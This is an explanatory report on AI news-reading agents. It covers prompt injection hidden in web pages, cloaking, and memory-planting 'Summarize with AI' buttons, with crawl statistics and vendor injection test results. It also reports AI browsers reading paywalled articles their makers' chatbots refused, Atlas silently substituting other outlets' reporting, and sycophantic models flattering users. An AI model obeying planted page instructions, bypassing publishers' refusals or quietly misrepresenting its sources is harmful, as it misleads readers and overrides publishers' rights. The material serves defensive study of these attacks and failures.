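Nobody will read 212 hidden posts, so the third column shows the one the agent was least sure about. If the reader wanted to see it, one click should restore it and add an exception. This kind of summary also fits what participants in the Pilot study said they wanted. Most rejected numerical detail under every post but liked seeing how much of their feed the rules had hidden overall.

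A reader who has filtered out war news because a brother is at the front does not want a weekly log of war headlines, so for filters like this the agent should say only how many posts it hid and show the rest on request. It should also keep the log on the reader's own device, because a list of the subjects someone avoids can reveal an illness or a bereavement.

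## Reading pages that try to steer the agent

Some web pages contain text that someone wrote to change what an agent tells its reader. Unlike a badly written rule, which can make a filter hide the wrong post by accident, this text is meant to interfere. An agent that follows it has stopped working for the reader, even though the reader's instructions haven't changed.

### Hidden orders, substituted pages and plain persuasion

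Suppose the owner of a closed smelter has a web page about lead in two nearby wells, and a worried resident asks an agent to summarize it. The owner could steer the summary in three ways:

- Prompt injection means placing text in a page or file so that an AI reading it will take it as an instruction. A sentence that people can't see might ask AI systems to describe the water as safe.
- The owner's server could recognize that the visitor is an AI agent and send it a version that never mentions lead, a practice called cloaking. The agent would then accurately summarize a page that no person has seen.
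- The owner could publish a one-sided page that everyone can read, and get twenty other sites to repeat it. An agent that collects articles might count the copies as twenty confirmations.

The one-sided page is ordinary persuasion, which the owner is entitled to publish. Models are susceptible to it. Zhou and Zhang found that emotional headlines changed models' assessments of how severe an event was. The agent should attribute the claims to the smelter's owner and trace repeated claims to their origin, so that twenty copies count as one source.

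Cloaking is the hardest technique to study. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) describes cloaking-style defenses against agents as recent and not yet widely adopted. It also acknowledges that its survey of the web would miss pages that send instructions only to particular agents.

### Why a model can mistake an article for an order

A language model may follow instructions written on a page because it receives commands and text together. A word processor receives them separately, so it doesn't carry out the sentences in a letter. The agent's software joins the developer's instructions, the reader's request and the page into what Rijo (2026), in *Explaining prompt injection*, calls one undifferentiated sequence of tokens. Developers can label the page's text and train the model to give it less weight. But the model learns only a tendency to respect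 the label, and an attacker may find wording that overcomes it.

Instructions are also a normal part of the news. "Residents must leave by 6 p.m." is an order and the main fact in the story, so the agent has to report it without acting on it.

People often can't see the text on a page that tries to steer an agent. In *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) describes a fake council page about garbage collection that contained six instructions for AI assistants. Four reached the model as ordinary text, because the software that extracts text from a page ignores the styling that hides it. One of the four was to tell the user that a subscription was free, although the visible price was £52.

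An agent can notice that a page is odd and still act on its hidden text. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave Claude and Codex a five-question algebra quiz with an invisible sixth problem. Both recognized that the document was peculiar but solved the extra problem anyway. This did no harm, and they could reasonably have taken the problem for part of the quiz. With a news page, though, the same confusion would lead an agent to summarize a hidden paragraph as if the newspaper had published it.

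### What hidden instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 suspicious phrases, added results from two other databases, and reviewed the matches. They confirmed 15,387 injected instructions on 11,722 pages. About 87% were invisible to people. The table shows what the instructions were for. Some had more than one purpose.

| Purpose | Instructions | Sites |
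|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI's output, mostly with nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Expose bots, such as those that fill in forms | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

A reader who gets random numbers instead of a summary will notice. Instructions to promote something are more worrying, because the summary may look normal even when the agent has obeyed them. These instructions included 502 demands for positive reviews and 542 demands that the AI cite a particular source, although the citation demands came from only two sites.

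In the main crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection. Someone who had an agent summarize 20 random pages a day would come across one about every 17 years. The true rate is higher, because the search could miss injections in other languages or unfamiliar wording. Exposure also depends on which sites people read. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and more common on some shopping and job sites, so a person comparing vacuum cleaners is probably more exposed than one reading a major newspaper. The problem may be growing, since a Google analysis that Khodayari and colleagues cite found a 32% increase in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

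### Buttons that plant a preference

If an assistant saves an injected instruction to memory, it can distort every later summary as well as the current one. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were attempting this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Such a button opens the reader's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

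In 60 days of reviewing links in email, Microsoft's researchers found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 legitimate companies, including health and finance businesses. Some used ready-made tools that marketers advertise as a way to get AI systems to cite a site. Microsoft counted attempts whether or not they succeeded. It found that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviors reported earlier no longer worked.

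In one of Microsoft's hypothetical cases, a company plants a memory in an assistant that one news outlet is the most reliable. The assistant may then take the headlines and framing of a daily digest from that outlet alone, while the reader believes the digest is balanced. The planted memory looks to the assistant like something the reader asked for, so an assistant that follows saved preferences more faithfully also serves the company better.

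Distrusting the text of web pages doesn't prevent this, because the words arrive in the reader's own message. So the assistant should show the whole request before sending it and ask before saving anything from it. Microsoft advises people to review their saved memories and delete any they don't remember creating. That would be easier if each memory showed its date and the page that led to it.

### What browser makers have disclosed

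Fortune (2025) reported in December that Brave had disclosed a flaw in Perplexity's Comet and warned that all AI browsers were vulnerable to injected instructions. Brave makes a competing browser, but other companies acknowledge the problem too. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker the company used to find weaknesses in its own browser before outside attackers could. ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* quotes OpenAI's view that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully solved".

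Outside researchers kept finding weaknesses in 2026. *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* (Horne, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX got all six tools it tested to leak data, and that most of their makers hadn't fixed the flaw. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes real sites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

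Readers may never find out that a page has skewed their agent's summary. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026) calls an attack covert if it succeeds and leaves no trace in the agent's final answer. In its experiments with four models, whether a successful attack was covert depended on whether the agent went back to the user's task after carrying out the attacker's. Those agents had tools, so they could do damage elsewhere while their answers looked normal. With a skewed summary, the damage is in the answer itself, and the reader would have to open the article to notice it.

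### How often attacks succeed

Khodayari and colleagues ran the test closest to news reading. They took 100 pages with real injections and had 13 models summarize each one in four formats, which made 5,200 trials. The models obeyed the injected instruction in 81 of those trials.

AI companies mostly test for harmful actions instead. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on September 1, reports two tests by the security firm Gray Swan. One draws on 1,804 attacks, collected from public competitions, that try to make agents leak or destroy data, compromise a system or send money. In the other, attack software that had practiced on earlier Claude models gets 200 attack attempts on each of 40 coding tasks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a browser test from July.

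| Test | Model | Tries | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing pages with real injections | 13 models | One per page and format | 3.9% with plain text, 1.1% with HTML |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Up to 15 | 1.0% |
| | Best model from another company | Up to 15 | 9.2% |
| | Most other companies' models | Up to 15 | 24% to 53% |
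| Gray Swan's attack software, with Anthropic's injection detectors on | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per task | 2.05% of tries, in 18 of 40 tasks |
| Browser agent | Claude Opus 5 | 129 scenarios | 0% |

These rates have fallen quickly. In an earlier Anthropic browser test, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 1.4% of cases even with improved safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, from September 22, reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test.

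A low rate mostly shows resistance to attacks that the testers already have. Opus 5's rate after 15 tries on Gray Swan's benchmark was 2.0% in July but 4.8% in September, probably because the September version included 670 more attacks. The test with 200 tries also shows that weaknesses can persist. If each try had an independent 2.05% chance, attackers would have succeeded at least once in about 98% of tasks. They did so in only 45%, so the successes were concentrated in certain tasks. An attacker who finds such a weakness can exploit it against everyone who visits the page.

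The companies are hard to compare because Anthropic published the comparison, and the other companies' models may or may not have had extra safeguards. Anthropic has also disclosed the most. VentureBeat reviewed safety documents from the first half of 2026 and found that Anthropic reported injection tests for four kinds of use, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

None of the companies' tests measures whether a summary became more favorable to someone. Khodayari and colleagues counted cases where a model followed the injected instruction instead of summarizing, so they could have missed summaries that were only slightly slanted. A developer could test for this by adding a hidden request for favorable coverage to some articles and having people compare the summaries with those of clean copies.

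### What each defense costs

The basic defense is to treat everything on a page as information, which the agent may report but never obey. Anthropic adds detectors that inspect incoming text, which cut the success rate of attacks in the coding test from 9.26% to 2.05%. But detection also produces false alarms. About half of the 31,206 passages that matched Khodayari and colleagues' list of phrases turned out not to be injections. Some were in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection, and an agent that deleted every match would ruin them.

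An agent can also read pages without access to accounts or memory. Fortune (2025) reported in October that OpenAI's Atlas had a "logged out mode" for this. *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) describes an attack on an agent with more access. A researcher got Anthropic's coding agent, which can run programs, to execute an attacker's code up to 80% of the time by having it summarize a page. Anthropic said the agent was working as designed. A news summarizer doesn't need to run programs, but without accounts it can't open articles the reader subscribes to, and without memory it can't apply the reader's settings. A good compromise is to give it the settings but save nothing from the page to memory. Isolation protects the reader's accounts, but a page can still manipulate the summary. Khodayari and colleagues gave their models only a page and a request, and some still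 followed instructions in the page.

Comparing the extracted text with what a person sees on the screen protects the summary. Models followed hidden instructions less often when they got HTML or a snapshot of the displayed page than when they got plain text, which gives no sign that a passage was hidden. Part of the improvement with HTML isn't resistance, since the models failed to produce a usable answer in 20.3% of those trials, mostly because the pages were too long. The comparison also takes time, and an agent that discarded all hidden text would serve blind readers worse, because some of that text is legitimate, such as the picture descriptions they rely on.

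The comparison exposes cloaking only if the agent has the reader's version of the page. An extension can use the copy already loaded in the reader's browser. A site can more easily recognize an agent that fetches its own copy from a company's data center. But sending the reader's copy to a cloud model may reveal private information. A small model on the reader's own machine avoids that but is less resistant to injections. Small models followed 8.0% of the injections in plain text, more than twice the rate of any larger group.

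An agent that asks for permission before every action can prevent a theft, but people who get too many requests start approving them without reading. A news agent rarely has to act, so it can ask each time before it saves a memory, follows a new source or shares an article. Asking doesn't prevent a skewed summary, because there is no action to approve.

### What the agent should tell the reader

If a page contains an instruction meant to mislead the reader, the agent should ignore it, briefly tell the reader it did so and still deliver the article. The reader may want to trust the site less, and an agent that kept quiet would be deciding for them that the instruction didn't matter.

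The note should describe the text without accusing the publisher, who may not have written it. About a fifth of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in material from outside contributors, such as job advertisements, and another 1.4% were in users' comments. The agent can log nonsense aimed at data collectors, since it doesn't try to mislead the reader. A hidden ban on copying is closer to a publisher's refusal to admit agents, so the agent shouldn't dismiss it as an attack.

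The agent also should not use such warnings for opinions. If it labeled an angry editorial "manipulation", it would be replacing the reader's view of the argument with its own.

Refusing to show the page would usually be paternalistic, because the reader asked for the article. It would also protect readers very little, since a hidden instruction works on software and can't hurt a person who reads the article. And it would let attackers stop agents from showing an investigative report by posting a comment with a hidden instruction under it.

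Blocking is easier to justify if the page itself endangers the reader, for example by imitating a bank to collect passwords. Even then, a warning that the reader can dismiss is enough, as with Mill's damaged bridge. If the agent receives conflicting versions of an article and can't tell which one human visitors see, it should decline to summarize, explain why and open the original so the reader can still read it.

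### A review with a hidden request for praise

Suppose a reader asks an agent to summarize a review of the Breva 3, a fictional air purifier. The visible review gives it three stars out of five. The purifier cleared smoke from a bedroom in 20 minutes, but it was loud at top speed and needs two $60 filters a year. The page also contains a hidden instruction for AI systems to write an entirely positive review.

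An agent that obeyed might write only that the Breva 3 clears smoke from a bedroom in 20 minutes. The review supports that sentence, so a check for unsupported claims would pass it. A more careful agent would work like this:

1. It reads the page in the reader's browser, compares the extracted text with the screen, and finds one sentence that people can't see.
2. It looks for an innocent explanation. The sentence doesn't describe a picture or belong to a menu. It addresses AI systems and asks for something that would mislead the reader.
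3. It removes the sentence and gives the rest to a model that has no tools, accounts or memory.
4. It checks the summary for missing facts as well as unsupported ones. The rating, the noise and the cost of filters all have to be there.
5. It saves nothing about the product or the site, and adds a note.

The reader sees this:

> The reviewer gives the Breva 3 three stars out of five. It cleared smoke from a bedroom in 20 minutes but was loud at top speed. It needs two filters a year, at $60 each.
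>
> *This page contains hidden text asking AI tools for a positive review. This summary ignores it.* Show hidden text | Open page

The agent doesn't call the review dishonest in its note, because it doesn't know who added the sentence. A reviewer who wanted to flatter the product would probably have given it more than three stars, so the sentence may have come from someone else, such as a seller whose product description appears on the same page.

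## Handling paywalls and publishers' refusals

An agent that ignores hidden instructions protects its reader. Getting past a paywall also benefits the reader, but at the expense of a publisher that needs some people to pay. Loyalty and paternalism both concern how an agent treats its own reader, so they don't settle what it owes anyone else.

### Two kinds of paywall

An overlay paywall sends the full article to the browser and hides it behind a pop-up that asks the reader to subscribe or log in, but software can still read the text underneath. A server-side paywall sends the article only after checking the reader's subscription, so a non-subscriber's browser never receives the text. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (2025), MIT Technology Review, National Geographic and the Philadelphia Inquirer use overlays, while The Wall Street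 Journal and Bloomberg check subscriptions on their servers.

A paywall overlay is easy to add to an existing site, and search engines can index the text behind it, but the publisher has to rely on visitors not to read that text. A server-side paywall keeps out any agent whose reader has no subscription. But once a subscriber logs in, the server sends the article to the subscriber's browser, and an agent there can read it too.

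### What robots.txt can and cannot do

Many publishers also use robots.txt, a public file in which a website lists the pages that automated visitors should stay away from. The file can name particular visitors, so a newspaper can admit Google's crawler (a program that collects pages) and turn away OpenAI's. But the file is only a request, and specification.website's *Robots for AI crawlers* advises sites to keep logins on paywalled material because robots.txt "is not a security boundary".

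AI companies also disagree about which visits robots.txt covers. OpenAI's GPTBot collects training material, while ChatGPT-User visits pages to answer a user's question. OpenAI warns in its documentation that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User, because a user started the visit. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that an earlier version applied the rules to both. Perplexity takes the same view as OpenAI, whereas Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file, according to Search Engine Journal. Search Engine Journal also reports European figures showing that ChatGPT-User had opened forbidden pages on nearly half of the sites whose robots.txt files named it.

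An agent inside a browser doesn't identify itself to the website. It sends its request for the page from the reader's own computer, and the website records an ordinary Chrome session. A publisher that tried to block such sessions might also turn away human readers.

| Who opens the page | What the website sees | Effect of robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| A crawler collecting training material, such as GPTBot | A bot that gives its name | The bot stays away if its maker honors the file |
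| A chatbot answering a question, such as ChatGPT-User | A bot that gives its name | Depends on the company |
| An agent in the reader's browser | What looks like a person using Chrome | Usually none |

### What the Tow Center's tests found

In October 2025, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism asked two AI browsers, OpenAI's Atlas and Perplexity's Comet, for the full text of a 9,000-word subscriber-only article in MIT Technology Review. Both browsers returned it. Given the same request, the companies' chatbots replied that they couldn't access the article because the magazine had blocked their crawlers. Each company's browser therefore got around a refusal that its chatbot respected, though perhaps the company didn't intend this.

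Atlas seemed to avoid reading pages from publishers that were suing OpenAI, and the researchers did not see Comet do this. When they asked Atlas to summarize an article from PCMag, whose owner Ziff Davis had sued OpenAI that April, it pieced together a summary from tweets about the article, syndicated versions, citations in other outlets and related coverage. When they asked for a New York Times article, Atlas instead summarized reporting by The Guardian, The Washington Post, Reuters and the Associated Press, three of which had licensing agreements with OpenAI.

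The researchers describe a few requests and don't give success rates. MediaPost, an advertising trade publication, relays a report that the technology site Gadgets 360 later repeated the request for the MIT Technology Review article and couldn't get it. The companies may have changed their software by then, or the result may vary from one attempt to the next.

The ChatGPT desktop app and a Chrome extension have since replaced Atlas, and the app lets users log in to their accounts on other sites. OpenAI's notice about the change, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, doesn't cover paywalls or publishers that are suing the company. The 2025 tests therefore show what a browser agent can do, but not how OpenAI's current products treat a particular newspaper.

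### May an agent do whatever its user may do?

EFF, a digital rights group, argues that a person who opens a website with an AI browser is the one visiting it, and that the browser's maker only supplies a tool. By this reasoning, a reader who is allowed to open an article and have a friend read it aloud is also allowed to have software read it. Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, warns in *German court decision* that if publishers controlled how their pages are displayed, people would need permission to enlarge the type or block trackers. Eyeo profits from altering pages, but its argument also applies to software that reads pages aloud to blind people.

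The opposing argument is that loyalty to a user gives an agent no rights against anyone else. A lawyer owes a client loyalty but may not break into an office to get documents the client needs. Similarly, a reader who hasn't paid for an article has no right to it that an agent could exercise.

Publishers add that journalism needs the income. Digiday's *No playbook, just pressure* describes their fear that they will lose clicks and their relationship with their audience to browsers that read and summarize articles. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Agents Are Coming for News. Can Publishers Reclaim Control?* quotes Lucky Gunasekara, founder of the media technology company Miso.ai, who sees no prospect of a fair market while "a black market exists". The article also cites a survey of more than 2,400 Canadian adults, commissioned by a publishers' association. In it, 71% agreed that their government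 should stop AI companies from taking and repackaging news without permission or payment, though the wording makes it hard to disagree.

The two sides are close because both depend on what the user is allowed to do. A subscriber is allowed to read the article, so an agent that reads it for the subscriber takes little that the publisher hasn't already sold. Someone without a subscription isn't allowed to read it, even if the software can reach the text.

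Unlike a friend reading aloud, a cloud-based agent sends the text to a company that might store it or use it to answer other people's questions. Scale also matters, because a few people who skip a newspaper's ads do it no harm, but a popular browser that skips them for everyone could put the newspaper out of business.

If agents bypassed paywalls and a newspaper closed as a result, its readers would suffer too, because it would no longer cover council meetings. But an agent would be paternalistic if it refused to bypass a paywall in order to protect its reader's long-term interest in journalism. It should refuse because the article is the publisher's to sell, which it can recognize without judging what is good for the reader.

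### Subscribers, pop-ups and closed doors

If the reader subscribes and is logged in, the agent should read the article and apply the reader's usual settings. The publisher may object that it sold access to a person and that a summary reduces the time a subscriber spends looking at ads, but subscribers have always been free to skim.

The publisher has a stronger claim over copies. OpenAI's policy for Atlas was to train models on the pages people viewed only if they opted in, though ChatGPT could still remember "key details" from pages whose publishers had blocked OpenAI's crawler. The Tow Center researchers found it unclear how much OpenAI was learning from articles that subscribers had unlocked. An agent should process a paywalled text for the subscriber's own request, preferably on the subscriber's machine, and then discard it. It should never use the text to answer someone who hasn't paid.

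When a publisher covers an article with a subscription pop-up, everyone understands that the article is meant for subscribers, and having the text load behind the pop-up doesn't give anyone else permission to read it. The argument for reading it without a subscription is that the publisher chose to send the text. A browser with JavaScript (the code that runs many pop-ups) turned off may display it without the reader doing anything unusual.

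An agent that reads only a page's code might not notice a paywall pop-up covering the article. Comparing the extracted text with what appears on the screen reveals the pop-up, as well as any hidden instructions. The agent should then use only what an ordinary visitor can see, usually the headline and a paragraph or two, and tell the reader that the rest is for subscribers. It can also check whether the reader has a forgotten login, a free article left that month, or library access.

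A publisher may also let everyone read an article but bar agents. If an agent is collecting articles for a morning digest, nobody is looking at the pages it opens, so it is acting much like a crawler and should obey robots.txt. If the reader already has the page open and asks for simpler wording, the case for helping is much stronger. The publisher has delivered its page, ads included, to a person, who may have dyslexia or be learning the language. Robots.txt covers fetching pages, which the reader's browser has already done. If the site's terms forbid AI tools, the agent should mention this before going ahead, because the reader may have agreed to those terms.

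An agent should also identify itself to websites that ask. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes Amazon's complaint that Comet's assistant shopped in customers' accounts without identifying itself. Identification has a real downside for readers, since a site could then admit only agents whose makers pay, or only its own. But if agents disguise themselves, publishers can refuse them only with measures that also inconvenience people, such as more logins and CAPTCHAs. When a site turns the agent away, the agent can open the page for the reader, whom the publisher hasn't refused.

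### When the agent offers a different article

Nobody owns the facts in a news story, so an agent may look for a free report of the same event. Often that is all the reader needs. For example, someone who wants to know when a storm will arrive doesn't need the forecast from a particular newspaper.

The situation is different if the reader asked for a particular article. Suppose a local newspaper spends months investigating the closed smelter and obtains memos showing that its owner knew about the lead five years ago. A reader asks for a summary of the article, which is behind a paywall. The agent instead summarizes a free wire report that the county has found lead in two wells, and doesn't tell the reader it has switched sources. Every sentence in the summary is accurate, but the reader now thinks the newspaper's investigation found only what was already known. The newspaper loses a possible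 subscriber, and the reader has no reason to look for the memos.

Rebuilding the article from passages quoted elsewhere may be worse. Other people chose those passages, sometimes to mock them, and the reader can't compare the result with the original. If the agent presents its reconstruction as the newspaper's article, the newspaper also gets the blame for any mistakes, as publishers did for headlines that Google's software wrote.

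An agent can also be disloyal in its choice of substitute. Atlas may have used OpenAI's licensing partners because they are large news organizations whose reports it had permission to read. But readers can't tell whether an agent picked the best report or one its maker had already paid for. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s Atlas browser sidesteps NYT and PCMag blocks* points out that publishers who block an AI company may send readers to a competitor.

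Columbia Journalism Review doesn't report whether Atlas told users about the switch. An agent that does so gives its reader a choice:

> This article is for subscribers, and the summary tool has not read it. A free wire report covers the lead in the wells but may lack the newspaper's own findings.
>
> Log in | Open the article | Summarize the wire report

The agent should summarize the other report only if the reader chooses it. Readers who always want a free alternative could set that as their default, provided each summary names its source. If the agent's maker has a deal with that source, the summary should mention the deal too.

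### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main American ruling on agents that use a person's account concerns shopping. Amazon tried to keep Perplexity's Comet assistant out of its store with technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court for Northern California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, vacated it on August 4.

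The appeals court's decision depended on how the assistant works. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains that the browser on the customer's computer requests the page from Amazon. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions but never contact Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is a tool rather than a person. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose customers to criminal liability.

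FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on August 18 to rehear the case. On September 10 the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court.

By the same reasoning, a company whose agent reads a newspaper in a subscriber's own browser is probably not breaking these hacking laws. The ruling gives much less support to a company that fetches articles with its own servers. The court stressed that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". WSGR Data Advisor lists contract, tort and copyright claims as still possible, along with claims under the federal ban on circumventing digital locks. A publisher might argue that an overlay paywall is such a lock, although a paywall that sends the text to every visitor is a weak example.

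The ruling may also shift some of the risk to readers. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) describes the decision as a clear improvement on the injunction. In comments on the same page, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where it leaves Perplexity's users if they are the ones accessing the site. A footnote in the opinion confirms that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A newspaper could likewise forbid agents in its subscription contract and cancel the accounts of people who use them, though it would probably hesitate to do that to paying customers.

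### Copyright and altered pages

Copyright is a bigger risk for news agents than hacking law. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in Manhattan in December 2023. Dow Jones and the New York Post sued Perplexity in the same court in October 2024. The Perplexity case is closer to news agents because its service answers questions from current articles. Copyright protects a journalist's wording but not the facts, so a short summary in new words is much safer than a 9,000-word copy.

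Even summaries can lead to a lawsuit if they follow an article closely. In November 2025, another Manhattan judge refused to dismiss publishers' claim that summaries by the AI company Cohere infringed their copyright. The ruling did not decide whether the summaries were infringing.

German courts are considering whether software may alter a page in the reader's browser. After failing to stop Adblock Plus with competition law, the publisher Axel Springer turned to copyright. A browser uses a page's code to build a temporary structure in memory, called the DOM, from which it draws the page. Adblock Plus stops the browser from requesting ads and hides other elements by changing that structure. Springer argues that its web pages are computer programs and that these changes modify them without permission.

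Two Hamburg courts rejected this argument, the second in 2023, according to heise's *Copyright*. On July 31, 2025, Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned the second decision and sent the case back to Hamburg, but it did not hold that ad blocking infringes copyright. IPKat's *To block or not to block, that is the question* (2025) explains that the lower court had not made clear what the protected program consisted of or why the ad blocker left it intact. The Federal Court also wanted the lower court to consider the bytecode, the intermediate code a browser generates as it runs a page.

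If the Hamburg court finds an infringement, it will also have to consider possible defenses. A publisher that puts a page online may have implicitly agreed to let it be displayed in altered form. Blocking ads may count as part of using the page for its intended purpose, and the law may permit the temporary copies involved. Eyeo also raises the question of whether the developer is liable for what its users do, which resembles the question that decided Amazon's appeal.

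Vigil and similar tools also change the page in the browser, so a win for Springer could threaten them. But a win for Eyeo wouldn't fully protect them, because a rewriting agent, unlike an ad blocker, replaces the journalist's sentences, which copyright may protect even if the page's code is not a program. An agent that only adds notes in the margin carries less legal risk.

Feed filters face opposition from platforms rather than publishers. Ethan Zuckerman, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, planned a browser extension called Unfollow Everything 2.0 that would let Facebook users empty their feeds by automatically unfollowing all their friends, groups and pages. Meta had threatened to sue the British developer of a similar tool. The Knight Institute's *Zuckerman v. Meta Platforms, Inc* describes the lawsuit the institute filed for Zuckerman on May 1, 2024, before the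 extension was released. He argued that Section 230, a federal law best known for protecting websites from liability for users' posts, also protects tools that let people control what they see.

On November 22, 2024, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley of the Northern California district court dismissed the case without prejudice, so Zuckerman can sue again. Knight Institute's *Federal Judge Says Challenge in Zuckerman v. Meta Cannot Go Forward Yet* attributes the dismissal to the judge's view that Zuckerman had to code the tool first. The Section 230 question therefore remains unanswered. Zuckerman had also asked the court to declare that the extension wouldn't violate the hacking laws or Meta's terms of service. The Amazon ruling probably weakens the hacking claim, since the extension would run in users' own browsers, but it doesn't help with the terms of service.

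### Licenses and payment per use

If agents paid publishers, readers could use agents on paywalled articles without readers or publishers losing out. The Really Simple Licensing standard lets publishers state in machine-readable form whether AI systems may train on, summarize or cite their articles, and for what payment. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol can give agents a controlled way to request articles, so publishers know what the agents took. In Britain, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition is trying to get publishers to negotiate from a common position.

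These schemes work only if AI companies adopt them. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Wikipedia offered a paid data service for years while AI companies scraped its pages for free, and began getting licensing agreements only after complaining publicly. Existing deals also don't guarantee that an AI system will represent the articles accurately.

NewsGuard, which rates news sites, has a chatbot that uses only sources NewsGuard considers reliable and gives publishers half the revenue, according to Twipe's *Publisher AI, Paywalls, and the Rise of Agents* (2026). A subscription costs $6 a month, so if a subscriber's questions draw on 30 publishers in a month, each gets an average of 10 cents. A publisher would need many such readers to replace the revenue from one ordinary subscription, though the chatbot may also reach people who would never have subscribed.

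Licenses can also affect what the reader gets. An agent that pays for each article has a reason to choose cheap ones, and one with a flat-rate deal has a reason to favor its partners. Readers should be able to see which sources an agent can't use and to search beyond its partners.

Publishers can also use a format called Skill.md to give agents instructions on how to present their work. They might ask agents to attribute quotations clearly, include citations or preserve an article's tone. An agent should follow the first two for every reader, because they make the result more accurate and easier to check. But a publisher's request to preserve the tone shouldn't override a reader's request for calmer wording.

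## Measuring effects on beliefs and on the range of news

An agent that labels every edit and respects every paywall can still leave its readers worse informed. Developers can find out whether it does only by measuring its effects on readers. They should choose the measures before a trial starts, because afterward they will be tempted to report whichever ones improved.

### Five outcomes to measure

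| Outcome | How to measure it | What a change doesn't show |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes | Ask for people's views on an issue before and after | Whether the new view is better founded |
| Factual knowledge | Quiz people on recent events, including facts an edit might drop | Whether they know the facts that matter to them |
| Trust | Ask about accurate and inaccurate stories separately | Whether people will check a doubtful story |
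| Range of sources and viewpoints | Record which outlets and opinions people see | Whether the additions are any good |
| Unaided judgment | Turn the agent off and have people look for faults in unedited articles | How long a loss of skill would last |

These outcomes have to be interpreted together. If people living near the closed smelter feel less hostile to its owner after using an agent for a month, the agent may have removed unfair language from their news, or it may have left out the reports of lead contamination. Quizzing them on the lead test results would show which.

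Satisfaction is the easiest outcome to measure, and Google cited it in defense of its AI headlines, but it can't show that an agent is loyal. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) had 1,065 Americans install a Chrome extension for two weeks. For a random 374 of them, the extension hid Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear on many search pages, and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google's usual pages. When a search triggered an Overview, people who saw it made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't. The Overviews cut these clicks by 38%, which Agarwal and Sen revise to 39.8% in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic*.

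Both groups were about equally satisfied with their searches, and more than 95% of each group noticed no change or weren't sure. Perhaps the links served people as well as the summaries did. The result also means that software can change where people get their information by more than a third without affecting their satisfaction, so an agent that quietly favored its maker's partners might get the same ratings as one that didn't.

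Satisfaction can even rise when an agent serves people badly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a flattering model made them less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship. Yet users rated the flattering answers as higher quality and were more willing to use those models again, according to CJR's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026).

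Flattery doesn't always do harm. In an experiment reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an ordinary model measurably flattered people but still made their choices more accurate when there was a correct answer. The paper acknowledges that politics may be different. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites a study in which flattering political conversations made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain.

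Satisfaction ratings are more informative when readers know what the agent changed. A developer could ask people to rate a week of edited news, show them the originals, and ask them to rate it again. If the ratings fall sharply, people were satisfied only because they didn't know what they had missed.

### How a search summary moved attitudes

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on attitudes. In it, 2,004 American adults saw an invented search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had 12 results in random order, of which four emphasized benefits, four emphasized harms, and four were neutral.

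For about four-fifths of the participants, the page also had a 100-word AI summary, either at the top or in the middle. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to write about either the benefits or the harms, using only what was in the results. Participants then rated the product or practice on six-point scales, such as harmful to beneficial, and answered questions about their intentions and about policy.

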